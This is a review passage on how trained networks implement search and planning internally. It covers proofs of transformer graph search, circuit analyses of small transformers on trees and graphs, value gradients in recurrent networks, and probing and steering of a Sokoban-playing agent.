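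A transformer with a few dozen layers could not look far ahead if it searched one step per layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) describes a faster method and gives computer-checked proofs of its results. The input lists the edges of a directed graph (arrows from one node to another), followed by a target and a starting node. The network writes a route one node at a time and may turn back at dead ends. Before each move, a transformer with *k* layers tests which neighbouring nodes can reach the target within a fixed distance. This lets it look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) moves ahead.

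The horizon doubles because each layer joins routes that earlier layers found. For every edge *u* → *v*, one token holds a list of the nodes reachable from *u* and another of those reachable from *v*. The first layer copies in the edge's end points, and the second adds their direct neighbours, so that each list covers a radius of one step. Each later layer takes every list, retrieves the lists of the nodes on it, and merges them. If *R*ᵣ(*w*) is the set of nodes within *r* steps of *w*, the merged set is the union of *R*ᵣ(*a*) over all *a* in *R*ᵣ(*w*), which is exactly the set of nodes within 2*r* steps of *w*.

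In a chain A → B → C → D → E, for example, A's list is {A, B} after the second layer, and C's is {C, D}. The third layer merges the lists of A and B, giving {A, B, C}, while C's list grows to {C, D, E}. The fourth layer merges the lists of A, B and C, so A's list now includes E. The radius has grown from 1 to 2 to 4, whereas value iteration would have needed four passes to reach 4. The last layer checks whether the target is on each neighbour's list. Excluding the first two layers and the last, a network with *k* layers has *k* − 3 for doubling the radius, and the move to the neighbour adds one more step. The search depth is therefore 2 moves with three layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten.

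This network searches within a forward pass, since it follows several candidates at once, computes where they lead and selects among them. But it doesn't estimate how good each candidate is. It tests whether each neighbour passes or fails, and takes the first that passes in a fixed order. Suppose the current node has edges to *v* and to the target, and *v* also has an edge to the target. If *v* comes first in the order, the network goes to *v* and takes two moves instead of one.

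A probe could still find something resembling a value estimate, because the lists are counts of routes, some counted several times, and a researcher might mistake a high count for a high value. But the final layer reduces every positive count to 1 before the network chooses a move, so the size of the count never affects the choice.

The construction also requires features that a language model may not have. Its tokens can attend to later tokens, as Leela's can. The counts multiply at each merge, and the number of bits the proof allows for storing them grows in proportion to 2^(*k*−3), about as fast as the horizon. However, Ma and Sojoudi mention that other researchers have found small trained transformers that merge sets of reachable nodes in a similar way.

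### Searches spread across outputs

If no neighbour passes the test, the network falls back on depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise returns to the node it came from. Ma and Sojoudi show that two layers are enough for this rule alone. The first layer copies each token's predecessor into it, so the token for *v* also holds its predecessor *u*. In the second layer, one attention head raises the scores of all nodes that the current node points to and cancels the scores of those already in the written route. Another head gives the node the search came from a lower score than unvisited neighbours get, so the search returns there only when none remain. In a dense graph of *N* nodes, a single layer would have to deliver on the order of *N*² bits to the last token, whereas the two-layer network needs about *N* log *N* bits per layer.

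The two-layer network searches over many outputs, using the route it has written as memory. In a single forward pass, it does not work out where any neighbour leads, so an interpretability researcher who studied one pass would find only a circuit for choosing the next permitted step.

The learning proof in the same paper covers this two-layer network. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and part of the second, start the remaining weights from a chosen pattern, and train on one graph whose nodes they relabel in every possible way. The error then tends to zero on all graphs with the same number of nodes. In their discussion of related work, they also write that training can reach the deeper look-ahead networks, but the theorem does not cover them.

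In that task the graph is in the input. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to discover a tree by moving through it. At each step the agent learns which node it is at and whether it is an inner node, a wrong leaf or the goal. The agent can go down to one of *k* children or back up, and it fails if it repeats an action at the same node.

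Their network has two attention heads. One looks up the actions the agent has already taken at the current node and suppresses them. The other reads the status labels. It favours going up at a wrong leaf and discourages it at an inner node.

Suppose a node has three children, and the second head gives each downward move a score of 1 and the upward move −3. The first head subtracts a total of 30 points, split equally among the actions already tried. After one child fails, its score is −29 and the other two still have 1. After all three fail, each has 1 − 10 = −9, so going up, at −3, is the best option and the agent backtracks. No part of the network represents that the branch is exhausted.

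Yang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour from a reward given only at the goal. After training on trees one level deep, the agent can leave a wrong leaf but does not reliably leave an inner node whose children have all failed, so its success rate shrinks exponentially with depth. Further training on trees two levels deep strengthens the suppression, and the agent then succeeds on deeper trees. The result is less surprising because the researchers had already restricted one head to reading past actions and the other to reading status labels, so training had to find the right strengths but not which head should read what.

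They also consider trees in which the goal lies more often in some branches than in others. The quickest policy then tries the most likely branch first, and the network can implement it by giving each downward action a fixed bonus. These bonuses are heuristics that set the order of the search. They look like value estimates for the candidates, but they are the same at every node and do not depend on what lies below it.

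Value estimates can also come from outside the network. In *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the input is the full record of a search so far, including the states visited, a noisy value for each and the children it revealed. The network must choose which unvisited state to explore next. Kim and colleagues use three layers for a greedy rule that picks the child of the best-rated parent. The first layer marks which states the search has visited, the second finds the unvisited children and fetches their parents' values, and the third takes the maximum. Twelve layers are enough for rules that walk down the tree from the root, including the one commonly used in Monte Carlo tree search.

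A single forward pass of the greedy network contains several candidates, a value for each, and a circuit that compares them, so the network would test positive for three of the four signatures. But it does not compute the candidates' consequences, because the environment supplies the values and the search happens over a sequence of choices. To distinguish this from search within a single pass, a researcher would have to trace where the values come from.

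Kim and colleagues use an idealised transformer, in which attention picks out exact matches and each layer may apply any function to a token. They stress that the existence of suitable weights does not show that training would find them, so they also trained ordinary eight-layer transformers on records of the same search rules. For the rules that choose directly among the unvisited states, the trained networks gave probabilities close to those of the original rule. For the rules that walk down from the root, the networks found rewards about as well as the originals, but their probabilities for the next state differed much more. Kim and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the training records, which left out the walk that the twelve-layer construction writes down at every step. It is a separate question whether a network can do such written steps internally, but Ma and Sojoudi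 cite a proof that transformers can learn to do so on a simple parity problem.

### Value information without a score for each move

A network that steers something continuous, such as a robot's joints, may hold value information in a form that has no entry for any particular action. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, study recurrent networks of this kind. Let *V*(*x*) be the lowest achievable future cost from a state *x*. Its gradient ∇*V*(*x*) gives the change in that cost when each part of the state shifts slightly. If an action *u* costs ½*Ru*², the best action is

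*u* = −*R*⁻¹ *g*(*x*)ᵀ ∇*V*(*x*)

where *g*(*x*) describes how actions move the system. For a cart 3 metres to the right of its target, with *V*(*x*) = 2*x*², the gradient is 12. With *R* = 4 and *g* = 1, the best action is −3, a push to the left. Nothing in this calculation compares a push to the left with a push to the right.

A probe for a score attached to each candidate action would find none here, even though the hidden state (the network's memory between steps) contained everything about future cost that the action depends on. The network would not be searching either, since it would compute the action directly from the gradient without comparing alternatives. The formula applies to states that can change by tiny amounts, so it does not carry over directly to board games or box-pushing puzzles.

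Leeftink and colleagues prove that certain recurrent networks can carry this gradient exactly in their hidden state if they observe the full state and have the right weights and starting memory. In these networks, the new hidden state is a linear function of the old one plus an offset, and both the function and the offset may depend on the latest observation. Two common designs, the LSTM and the GRU, are not in this class.

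To test whether training produces such memories, Leeftink and colleagues trained six types of recurrent network to steady an oscillating system from partial measurements, then measured how well a linear map could recover the true gradient from the hidden state. The state of the system already predicts much of the gradient, with an *R*² of 0.870 on the optimal trajectories, so the hidden state had to beat that kind of baseline to show anything more. When the networks trained on reward alone, only one type clearly did, with an *R*² of 0.909, while the LSTM reached 0.727. The researchers then added a training term that pushed the hidden state towards the gradient of a second network, which was learning to predict future returns. With this term, five of the six types clearly beat their baselines. The GRU scored highest, at 0.950, although the proof does not cover it, so the training objective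 mattered more than whether the proof covered the network.

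## Small transformers taken apart on trees and graphs

Researchers have to study a trained network to work out which algorithm it learned. They have come closest to a full account with transformers of two to eight layers trained on a single task, such as finding a route through a tree or a graph. They can test almost every component of a network that small. The tasks also have exact answers, so it is clear what a correct algorithm would have to compute.

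### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer to find the path from the root of a binary tree to one of its leaves. Each tree had 16 randomly labelled nodes. The prompt listed the tree's 15 edges, the goal leaf and the root, in that order, and the network wrote the path one node at a time. It had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. About 2 × 10^20 such trees exist, so it could not have memorised them.

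At each fork, the network must determine which branch leads to the goal before it outputs the next node. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it does this by backward chaining, which starts at the goal and moves up the tree from each node to its only parent.

In one example tree, the root R leads to A and X. A starts a single chain, A → B → C → D → E → G. X leads to Y, which has two leaves, Z and W. The goal is Z. In layer 1, the attention head copies the upper node of each edge onto the token for the lower node, so the token for Y in the edge X → Y then holds both X and Y. It also copies the goal onto the last token of the prompt, where the network produces its answer. In layer 2, the head at the last token finds the edge that ends in Z and copies its upper node, Y. Layer 3 finds the edge that ends in Y and copies X, and layer 4 copies R. R is the current position, so the network outputs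 X, the next node on the path to Z. The network doesn't use W or the branch under A to find this answer.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree deduction heads. Layer 1 only prepares the edges and the goal, so a network with *L* layers can climb at most *L* − 1 edges this way, or five in this six-layer network.

Probes confirmed that layer 1 does this preparation. Their F1 scores penalise both misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. After layer 1, a probe on the token for an edge's lower node recovered the whole edge with an F1 of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before the layer. The F1 for reading the goal from the last token rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

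The causal evidence for the climb comes from causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal, swapping its output between any two trees with the same node in that position should make no difference. When the researchers made such swaps at each layer, the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. A head that had no effect on the network's answer would also pass this test, but attention heads are the only route from the edge list to the last token, so some of them must matter. On longer paths, the account still held for the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two made the network confidently wrong, so those layers must do something else when the goal is far away.

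### Partial paths in spare tokens

In the example tree, G is six edges below R, one more than the deduction heads can climb. To handle such cases, the network also climbs from other nodes, at tokens that Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These are commas, or tokens whose information the network has already copied elsewhere, so it can use them as working memory. The table gives the node that each layer adds at three places. The last column is a register token that happens to start from C.

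| Layer | Last token, goal Z | Last token, goal G | Register token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | G | C |
| 2 | Y | E | B |
| 3 | X | D | A |
| 4 | R | C | R |
| 5 and 6 | Choose X | Join the two paths at C and choose A | |

Neither partial path is long enough by itself, but both contain C, so together they connect R to G.

The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, and tokens in this network can draw only on earlier ones, so the network computes these partial paths without any information about the goal. The starting node depends mostly on the register's position in the prompt. For instance, the register at position 36 usually starts from node 6, and switches to another only if node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the edge list. The network therefore computes partial paths, some of which may turn out to be useful, rather than picking promising subgoals.

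After layer 4, a probe on the register tokens recovered their partial paths with an F1 of about 0.93. To test whether the network used these paths, the researchers replaced the register activations there with activations from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a significant effect beyond that, as the climbing limit predicts. It is less clear how the last layers join the paths, and *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) notes that nobody has explained the exact circuit. The analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although other orders seemed to produce similar mechanisms with different registers.

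When chaining and merging are not enough, the network uses a simpler rule in its last two layers. For each edge, the heads raise the score of the parent node and lower the score of the child, but they skip edges leaving the current position. When the current position is R, node B gets one increase from B → C and one decrease from A → B, which cancel. The leaf W gets only a decrease. A and X get only increases, because the heads skip R → A and R → X. The rule thus favours children that have children of their own over dead ends. It can't choose between A and X, but it works well on long paths, where Brinkmann and colleagues note that the trees branch less.

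### Reachable sets at every vertex

In a tree, only one path joins any two nodes, and Ma and Sojoudi remark that this largely removes the need for search. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, instead used directed acyclic graphs, which have no directed cycles but allow a node to have several parents. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. In one of their examples, the edges are 8 → 3, 8 → 4, 3 → 6, 4 → 1 and 2 → 3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6, so the answer is 3.

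They measure difficulty by lookahead, the length of the path to the goal or of the longest rival path from the start, whichever is shorter. Both 8 → 3 → 6 and 8 → 4 → 1 have two edges, so the lookahead is 2. If all rival paths were short, a network could rule them out without searching as far as the goal.

Whether the network learned to handle long lookaheads depended on its training graphs. Random graphs almost never have a lookahead above 6, and a six-layer network trained on them got 93% right at a lookahead of 4 but only 26% at 5. Saparov and colleagues built a "balanced" set of graphs with every lookahead equally common. Each graph contains a chain from start to goal and rival chains of the same length or one edge longer. Another chain leads into the start, so that the network can't recognise the start as the only vertex without a parent. Extra vertices with random connections disguise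 this structure. After 883 million examples of up to 41 vertices, the network scored at least 96% at every lookahead up to 20. A network trained only on lookaheads up to 12 scored 96% at 14, but 67% at 16 and about 50% at 20.

Unlike backward chaining, the algorithm they propose stores, in the token for each vertex, a set of vertices that can be reached from it. In every layer, each token finds a vertex at the edge of its set and adds that vertex's set to its own. Suppose the start, 1, leads to the goal by the chain 1 → 2 → … → 9, and to a dead end by the chain 1 → 10 → 11 → … → 17. The network has to choose between 2 and 10.

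| After layer | Set at vertex 2 | Set at vertex 6 | Set at vertex 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 6–7 | 10–11 |
| 2 | 2–4 | 6–8 | 10–12 |
| 3 | 2–6 | 6–9 | 10–14 |
| 4 | 2–9 | 6–9 | 10–17 |

In layer 4, the model adds vertex 6's set of reachable vertices, which already includes the goal, vertex 9, to vertex 2's set. Vertex 10's set never contains 9, so the right move is 2. The distance each set covers doubles with each layer, as in Ma and Sojoudi's proved construction. Backward chaining from 9 would have reached only vertex 6 by layer 4.

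### How strong the evidence for merging is

Saparov and colleagues extracted the network's computation without assuming this algorithm. For a given input, they set each attention weight in the last layer to zero or to a large value and marked the weights whose change affected the answer. They then did the same in earlier layers, also marking weights that affected those already marked. Next, they changed vertex labels and removed position information to find which parts of the input each marked weight depended on. Finally, they linked the marked operations from input to output and dropped any that did not lead there. They counted an input as explained if every vertex on the correct path was carried to the last token by an unbroken series of merges.

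Merging explained between 92% and 99% of inputs at each lookahead for the network trained on balanced graphs, but at most 5% for an untrained network. For the network trained on random graphs, merging explained 88% of inputs at a lookahead of 5, although the network answered only 26% correctly. The test can therefore find the right information arriving at the last token even when the network then chooses the wrong vertex.

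The test also provides little evidence about the losing branches, because it requires merges only along the correct path. The results fit the hypothesis that the network builds sets for all vertices at once, but they don't establish it. None of the steps changes a stored set to check whether the answer changes accordingly. In the example, inserting 9 into vertex 10's set should make the network more likely to choose 10. That result would be much stronger evidence that the network compares the two branches.

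The network does not merge as efficiently as it could. Only 69% to 86% of its merges, depending on the lookahead, combined the largest sets available at that layer. Saparov and colleagues point out that training did not push it to merge more efficiently, since it had more layers than it needed. They use this inefficiency to explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on much longer ones.

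Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a faster version of merging in a simplified transformer that predicts which vertices of an undirected graph are connected. If every vertex stores the set of vertices within *r* steps, the sets of two vertices up to 2*r* steps apart can overlap. Attention then copies sets between vertices whose sets overlap, which extends the reach to 3*r*. In a row of ten vertices numbered from 0, vertex 0 begins with 0–1, reaches 3 after one layer and 9 after two. They prove that *L* layers can handle distances up to 3^*L*, and that no choice of non-negative weights handles every graph beyond that. Their trained networks matched this limit, answering reliably for pairs up to 9 steps apart with two layers and 27 with three.

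### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Merging should make long searches take little computation, but networks have increasing trouble learning it as graphs grow. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum size approached 50 vertices. Increasing network size from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters had no consistent effect on the amount of training needed for graphs of up to 31 vertices. The same difficulty appeared when Saparov and colleagues wrote the edges as English sentences and asked for the next step of a proof.

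They also let the network search over many outputs, so that each forward pass only had to choose the next step. In one version it continued a depth-first search, and in another it alternated between selecting a visited vertex and naming one of its unvisited children. Three or four layers were enough, but training still became harder as the graphs grew, and larger models did not help. For the depth-first version, inserting blank tokens at random between the visited vertices taught the network to backtrack further. This raised accuracy on backtracks of 15 vertices from 15% to 87%, but did not help with larger graphs.

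Other results on written steps are more encouraging. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on graphs of every size from 5 to 35 vertices when the network writes out a long record before deciding whether one vertex can reach another. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies one-layer transformers that write the path from the goal up to the root of a tree and then reverse it. In *The Depth Ceiling*, models that wrote out the backward path solved graphs 20 steps deep after only 20 training updates. These results may differ from those of the depth-first networks because the tasks differ. The first paper's task requires only a yes or no, and the other two use trees or equal branches from a single centre, where the backward route never forks. The depth-first networks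 had to handle irregular graphs and choose among several open branches.

Without written steps, the mixture of training examples seems to matter more than the size of the model. In *The Depth Ceiling*, each model trained on graphs of a single depth, so it had no easier problems to build on. Small transformers trained from scratch managed three steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B managed five after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and no model trained directly on six or more did better than guessing. Yet a strategy learned on shallower graphs could work at depths of up to eight. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model since surpassed by newer ones, reached seven from a few examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. The main difficulty is therefore finding the step to repeat. A network that has learned this step can apply it somewhat further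 than it was trained to.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) offers a similar explanation for why balanced graphs work. In the star-shaped version of the task, the network must write a whole branch from the centre to the goal. During training it sees the correct previous node at every step, so it can predict each node after the first by looking up one edge. Only predicting the first node teaches it to work back from the goal. Hiding some of the previous nodes, or mixing branches of different lengths, makes the network practise part of this backward search, and small networks can then learn the task. These remedies, too, failed on larger graphs.

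Ye and colleagues give another reason why easy examples help. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 vertices, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of that kind but failed almost completely on two separate chains of ten vertices. Their analysis of the simplified version found that training on examples beyond the 3^*L* limit strengthens a heuristic based on the number of edges at each vertex, which treats two well-connected vertices as probably in the same connected component. Training on examples within the limit suppresses this heuristic and strengthens the merging. When they removed the examples beyond the limit, standard transformers also learned the algorithm.

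### Comparing the directions

None of these studies found clear evidence of a third method, forward expansion, which builds plans from the current state towards the goal. The closest is a conjecture in *The Depth Ceiling* that, on graphs with two branches, the network may have followed one branch and chosen the other if the first missed the goal. On these graphs, attention did not favour the path to the goal, even in networks that solved the task.

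| | Forward expansion | Backward chaining | All-vertex merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per layer | Extend every open branch by one step | Look up one parent (more if nodes have several) | Merge sets at every vertex |
| Information to store | Everything reached, and the first move that led there | One path | A set for every vertex |
| Depth with *L* layers | About *L* − 1 | *L* − 1 | Up to 2^(*L*−1) |
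| Signatures | Several candidates, iterated update | Iterated update along one line | Destinations of several candidates, iterated update |

For a goal 20 moves away, the first two methods need about 21 layers and merging needs six, plus any needed to read off the answer. Merging needs little extra computation in a transformer, since attention compares all pairs of tokens in each layer anyway, but it needs more memory. With 41 vertices, the sets contain up to 41 × 41 = 1,681 yes-or-no entries, which the network has to keep distinct. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer block repeated log₂ *n* times (rounded up) can solve connectivity on any graph of *n* vertices, but its construction uses *n*³ padding tokens as extra storage. A graph of 30 vertices would take five repetitions and 27,000 padding tokens. Brinkmann's network used its commas for a similar purpose.

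Editing a branch that does not lead to the goal can help distinguish the methods. Suppose the goal in the example tree is Z and an experimenter cuts the edge A → B. Pure backward chaining from Z would give the same states at the last token as before. Forward expansion would lose everything below A, and a merging network would store a smaller set at A. Brinkmann's network combines chaining with some merging, so its register tokens might change even though its answer would not. The Sokoban agent combines methods differently, extending plans from both ends.

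### Search or parallel reachability

Backward chaining in a tree is look-ahead but not search, because the network traces a route from the goal to its current position without ever representing the wrong branches. The only part of Brinkmann's network that handles alternative moves side by side is the fallback rule, a one-step look-ahead that checks whether each child is a leaf.

Frydenlund asks whether such tasks involve planning at all. In one experiment, the network had to write down the first and last node of every branch before answering. It could list the first nodes in order, but it rarely learned to match each one with the end of its branch, and solved the task in only 4 of 80 trials. Matching them only requires following edges, with no choices to make. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the branch, and warns against using graph search as a stand-in for search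 in general.

All-vertex merging has a better claim to being search. If the network builds a set for each neighbour of the start and picks the one whose set contains the goal, it searches as Ma and Sojoudi's construction does, exploring every branch and giving each candidate a pass or fail. That is enough for a graph with a single goal but would not be for chess, where almost every move leads to positions that are neither won nor lost and the network has to rank them. The claim also depends on the network building sets for the neighbours that don't lead to the goal, and the evidence for that is thin.

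Networks can attach graded values to the vertices of a graph. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studies a graph neural network, in which each vertex updates its state from its neighbours' states. Trained to compute shortest distances, the network used the Bellman–Ford algorithm. Each vertex *v* holds an estimate *d*(*v*) of its distance from the source and replaces it with the smallest *d*(*u*) + *w*(*u*, *v*) over its neighbours *u*, where *w* is the length of the connecting edge. The paper's circuit-finding method reduced the network's 18,240 connections to ten parameters that perform this update. The network repeatedly updates a value for each vertex, much like value iteration. However, its designers had already built in the minimum, so training only had to learn the addition.

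Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, found that a transformer can also score its candidates without iterating. They trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in graphs of up to ten vertices. They looked for step-by-step chaining like that in Brinkmann's network and found no evidence of it. After the first layer, the network represents each edge as a point in space. Distances between these points have a correlation of 0.92 with those from a spectral embedding, a mathematical method that places well-connected edges near one another. In the second layer, some heads attend to edges at the current vertex and others to edges at the target. Cohen and colleagues infer that the network moves along whichever edge at the current vertex lies closest to an edge at the target.

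They wrote this rule as an ordinary program, which found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the network. The rule also implies that a network needs more dimensions than the graph has edges, and a graph with ten vertices can have 45 edges. Networks with 64 dimensions learned the task, while those with 32 learned it only when the graphs had fewer edges. This evidence is indirect, since they did not move an edge's point to see whether the network's choice changed to match. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found a related effect in networks that memorise a graph in their weights instead of reading it from the prompt. Their representations of the vertices reflect how the vertices connect over several steps, even without training to find paths. In such networks, a probe could find a distance estimate for each candidate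 move, although the network never follows any of the routes.

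## Plans decoded from a Sokoban-playing agent

The small transformers in the graph studies answer one question and stop. A game-playing agent has to choose again after every move, and one bad move may make the game unwinnable. The best-studied agent of this kind plays Sokoban. Researchers have examined it mainly with probes, then used steering to check that the network uses the information the probes decode.

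### Sokoban and the claim that the agent plans

In Sokoban, a player moves up, down, left or right on a grid and must push every box onto a target. Moving into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner can never be moved out. The levels in these studies have an 8 × 8 playing area, four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for each step. It can therefore earn an immediate reward for a push that makes the level unsolvable.

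Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC architecture in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and claimed that it learns to plan. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards alone, without a built-in planning procedure or a model that predicts the effects of its moves. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 channels, or 32 numbers per square. The layers pass information mostly between neighbouring squares, though each also receives a summary of the whole board. All three layers run for three ticks before each action.

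Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They asked whether a network that imitated a planning program almost perfectly should count as planning, and did not want a definition that ruled it out. They tested for three things that they expected of a planner:

- It should cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent solved 99% of test levels after a billion training steps, compared with 96% for a large convolutional network without recurrence and 56% for a value iteration network adapted to the game. Its success rate fell by only 3.5% when levels had seven boxes instead of four.
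- It should learn from few examples. When it trained on 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one tick.
- It should benefit from extra time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

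These results fit planning, but they also fit a large set of good heuristics that take several ticks to compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They trained their own DRC agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels from the easiest set. They counted the agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

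### Two labels for every square

Moves in Sokoban change only nearby squares, so Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. They defined two labels for each square. One gives the direction of the agent's next move onto that square, and the other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if no such move or push will happen.

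Suppose five squares lie in a row, with the agent on square 1, a box on square 2 and a target on square 5. If the agent pushes the box to the target, the box label is "right" on squares 2, 3 and 4, and "never" on square 5. Once the box has left square 2, the label there becomes "never", unless the agent will later push another box off it. The labels describe what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended.

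A probe for one label on one square takes that square's 32 numbers and predicts one of five classes, so it has only 32 × 5 = 160 parameters. A larger probe takes a 3 × 3 patch and has 1,440. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw board. Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". The researchers therefore used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes, giving rare directions as much weight as "never".

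| What the probe reads | Agent moves, one square | Agent moves, 3 × 3 patch | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3 × 3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

A larger patch helps probes on the raw board much more than probes on the agent's memory. This suggests the agent stores each label at the matching square rather than spreading it over the neighbours.

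Bush and colleagues also tested a rival idea, that the agent stores its plan as a list of actions. They trained probes with 10,240 parameters on a layer's entire memory to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead, but these did only a little better than probes on the raw board. The plan therefore seems to record the route each box will take, but often not which box the agent will push first.

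### How a decoded plan takes shape

Running the one-square probe on all 64 squares produces a picture of arrows. In most pictures the arrows form connected routes from boxes to targets, and early in an episode they often cover the whole solution. Bush and colleagues drew these pictures after successive ticks and steps in levels they designed for the purpose, and found several recurring patterns.

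Some routes start as a single arrow at a box and grow towards a target (forward expansion), while others start next to a target and grow back towards a box (backward chaining). In some levels the two kinds of segment meet in the middle. Several segments can also grow during the same tick because a convolutional layer works on every square at once, while an ordinary search program extends one position at a time. Bush and colleagues describe the whole process as parallelized bidirectional search.

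Other pictures show routes that disappear. In one level, the arrows after the first tick lead a box down a corridor to the nearest target, but the box would block the corridor and the agent could not get around it to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In other levels, two boxes start with routes to the same target, and one is later rerouted to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first step, a route around the wall appeared within a few steps.

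Bush and colleagues treat these changes as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They show five examples of each pattern but don't report how often it occurs in ordinary levels. The examples also don't establish that the agent searches among rival plans. Segments that grow at the same time usually belong to different boxes, so they are parts of one plan. An abandoned route is closer to a rejected plan, but a local rule could also remove it, such as one that erases any arrow where the agent has no room to stand behind the box.

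In the reverse experiment, the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route in five examples. The decoded plan switched to the shorter route in three of them and kept the old route in the other two. An agent that compared all available routes again at every step should have switched each time. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may represent some routes as complete and stop working on them.

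### Better plans after more ticks

If the agent builds its plan step by step, the plan should improve with more computation. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and ran the probes after each tick. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both labels and in all three layers. The board did not change while the agent stood still, so the rise cannot come from the solution getting nearer. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a separate DRC agent and also found that its decoded box routes became longer and more accurate during thinking steps.

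The agent might still have been only refining an initial guess, so Bush and colleagues checked whether it needs more ticks to account for more distant consequences. They used levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns a reward but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way first.

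The researchers built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half of them, the agent needed no thinking steps for a corridor of 2 squares, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. Each extra thinking step, which lasts three ticks, therefore let the agent handle about four more squares. In the longest corridors, the pictures show the agent's planned path growing back from the far end. When the path reaches the entrance, the plan changes from pushing the box onto the near target to pushing it out of the way. This is the study's best evidence for an iterated update, because the horizon grows with the number of ticks and the choice changes when the horizon reaches the relevant square.

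The agent can also gain time by itself. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in cycles, returning to an earlier position, and that its decoded plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. When they trained an agent with a small bonus for standing still, it replaced some of the walking with standing, but the total number of steps it spent in cycles stayed the same. Both results support their explanation that the agent paces to get more ticks before a push it cannot undo.

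### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues steered it by adding the vectors that the probes had learned, one for each class, to its memory at chosen squares. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long path, and another 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or long route. Without steering, the agent takes the short option. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

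| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the probe vectors. Their success rates at changing the agent's path had a standard deviation of between 33 and 38 percentage points across five sets, so some sets must have worked often. The agent has only two sensible options in these levels, and almost any disturbance of the short path may send it down the other. The box result in layer 3 is more persuasive than the higher scores for the agent's path because random vectors almost never produced it.

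The edit marks only the start of the long route, but in the published examples, the plans decoded afterward show arrows along the rest of it, so the agent appears to complete the plan from one edited move. Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's paths than for the box routes. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares.

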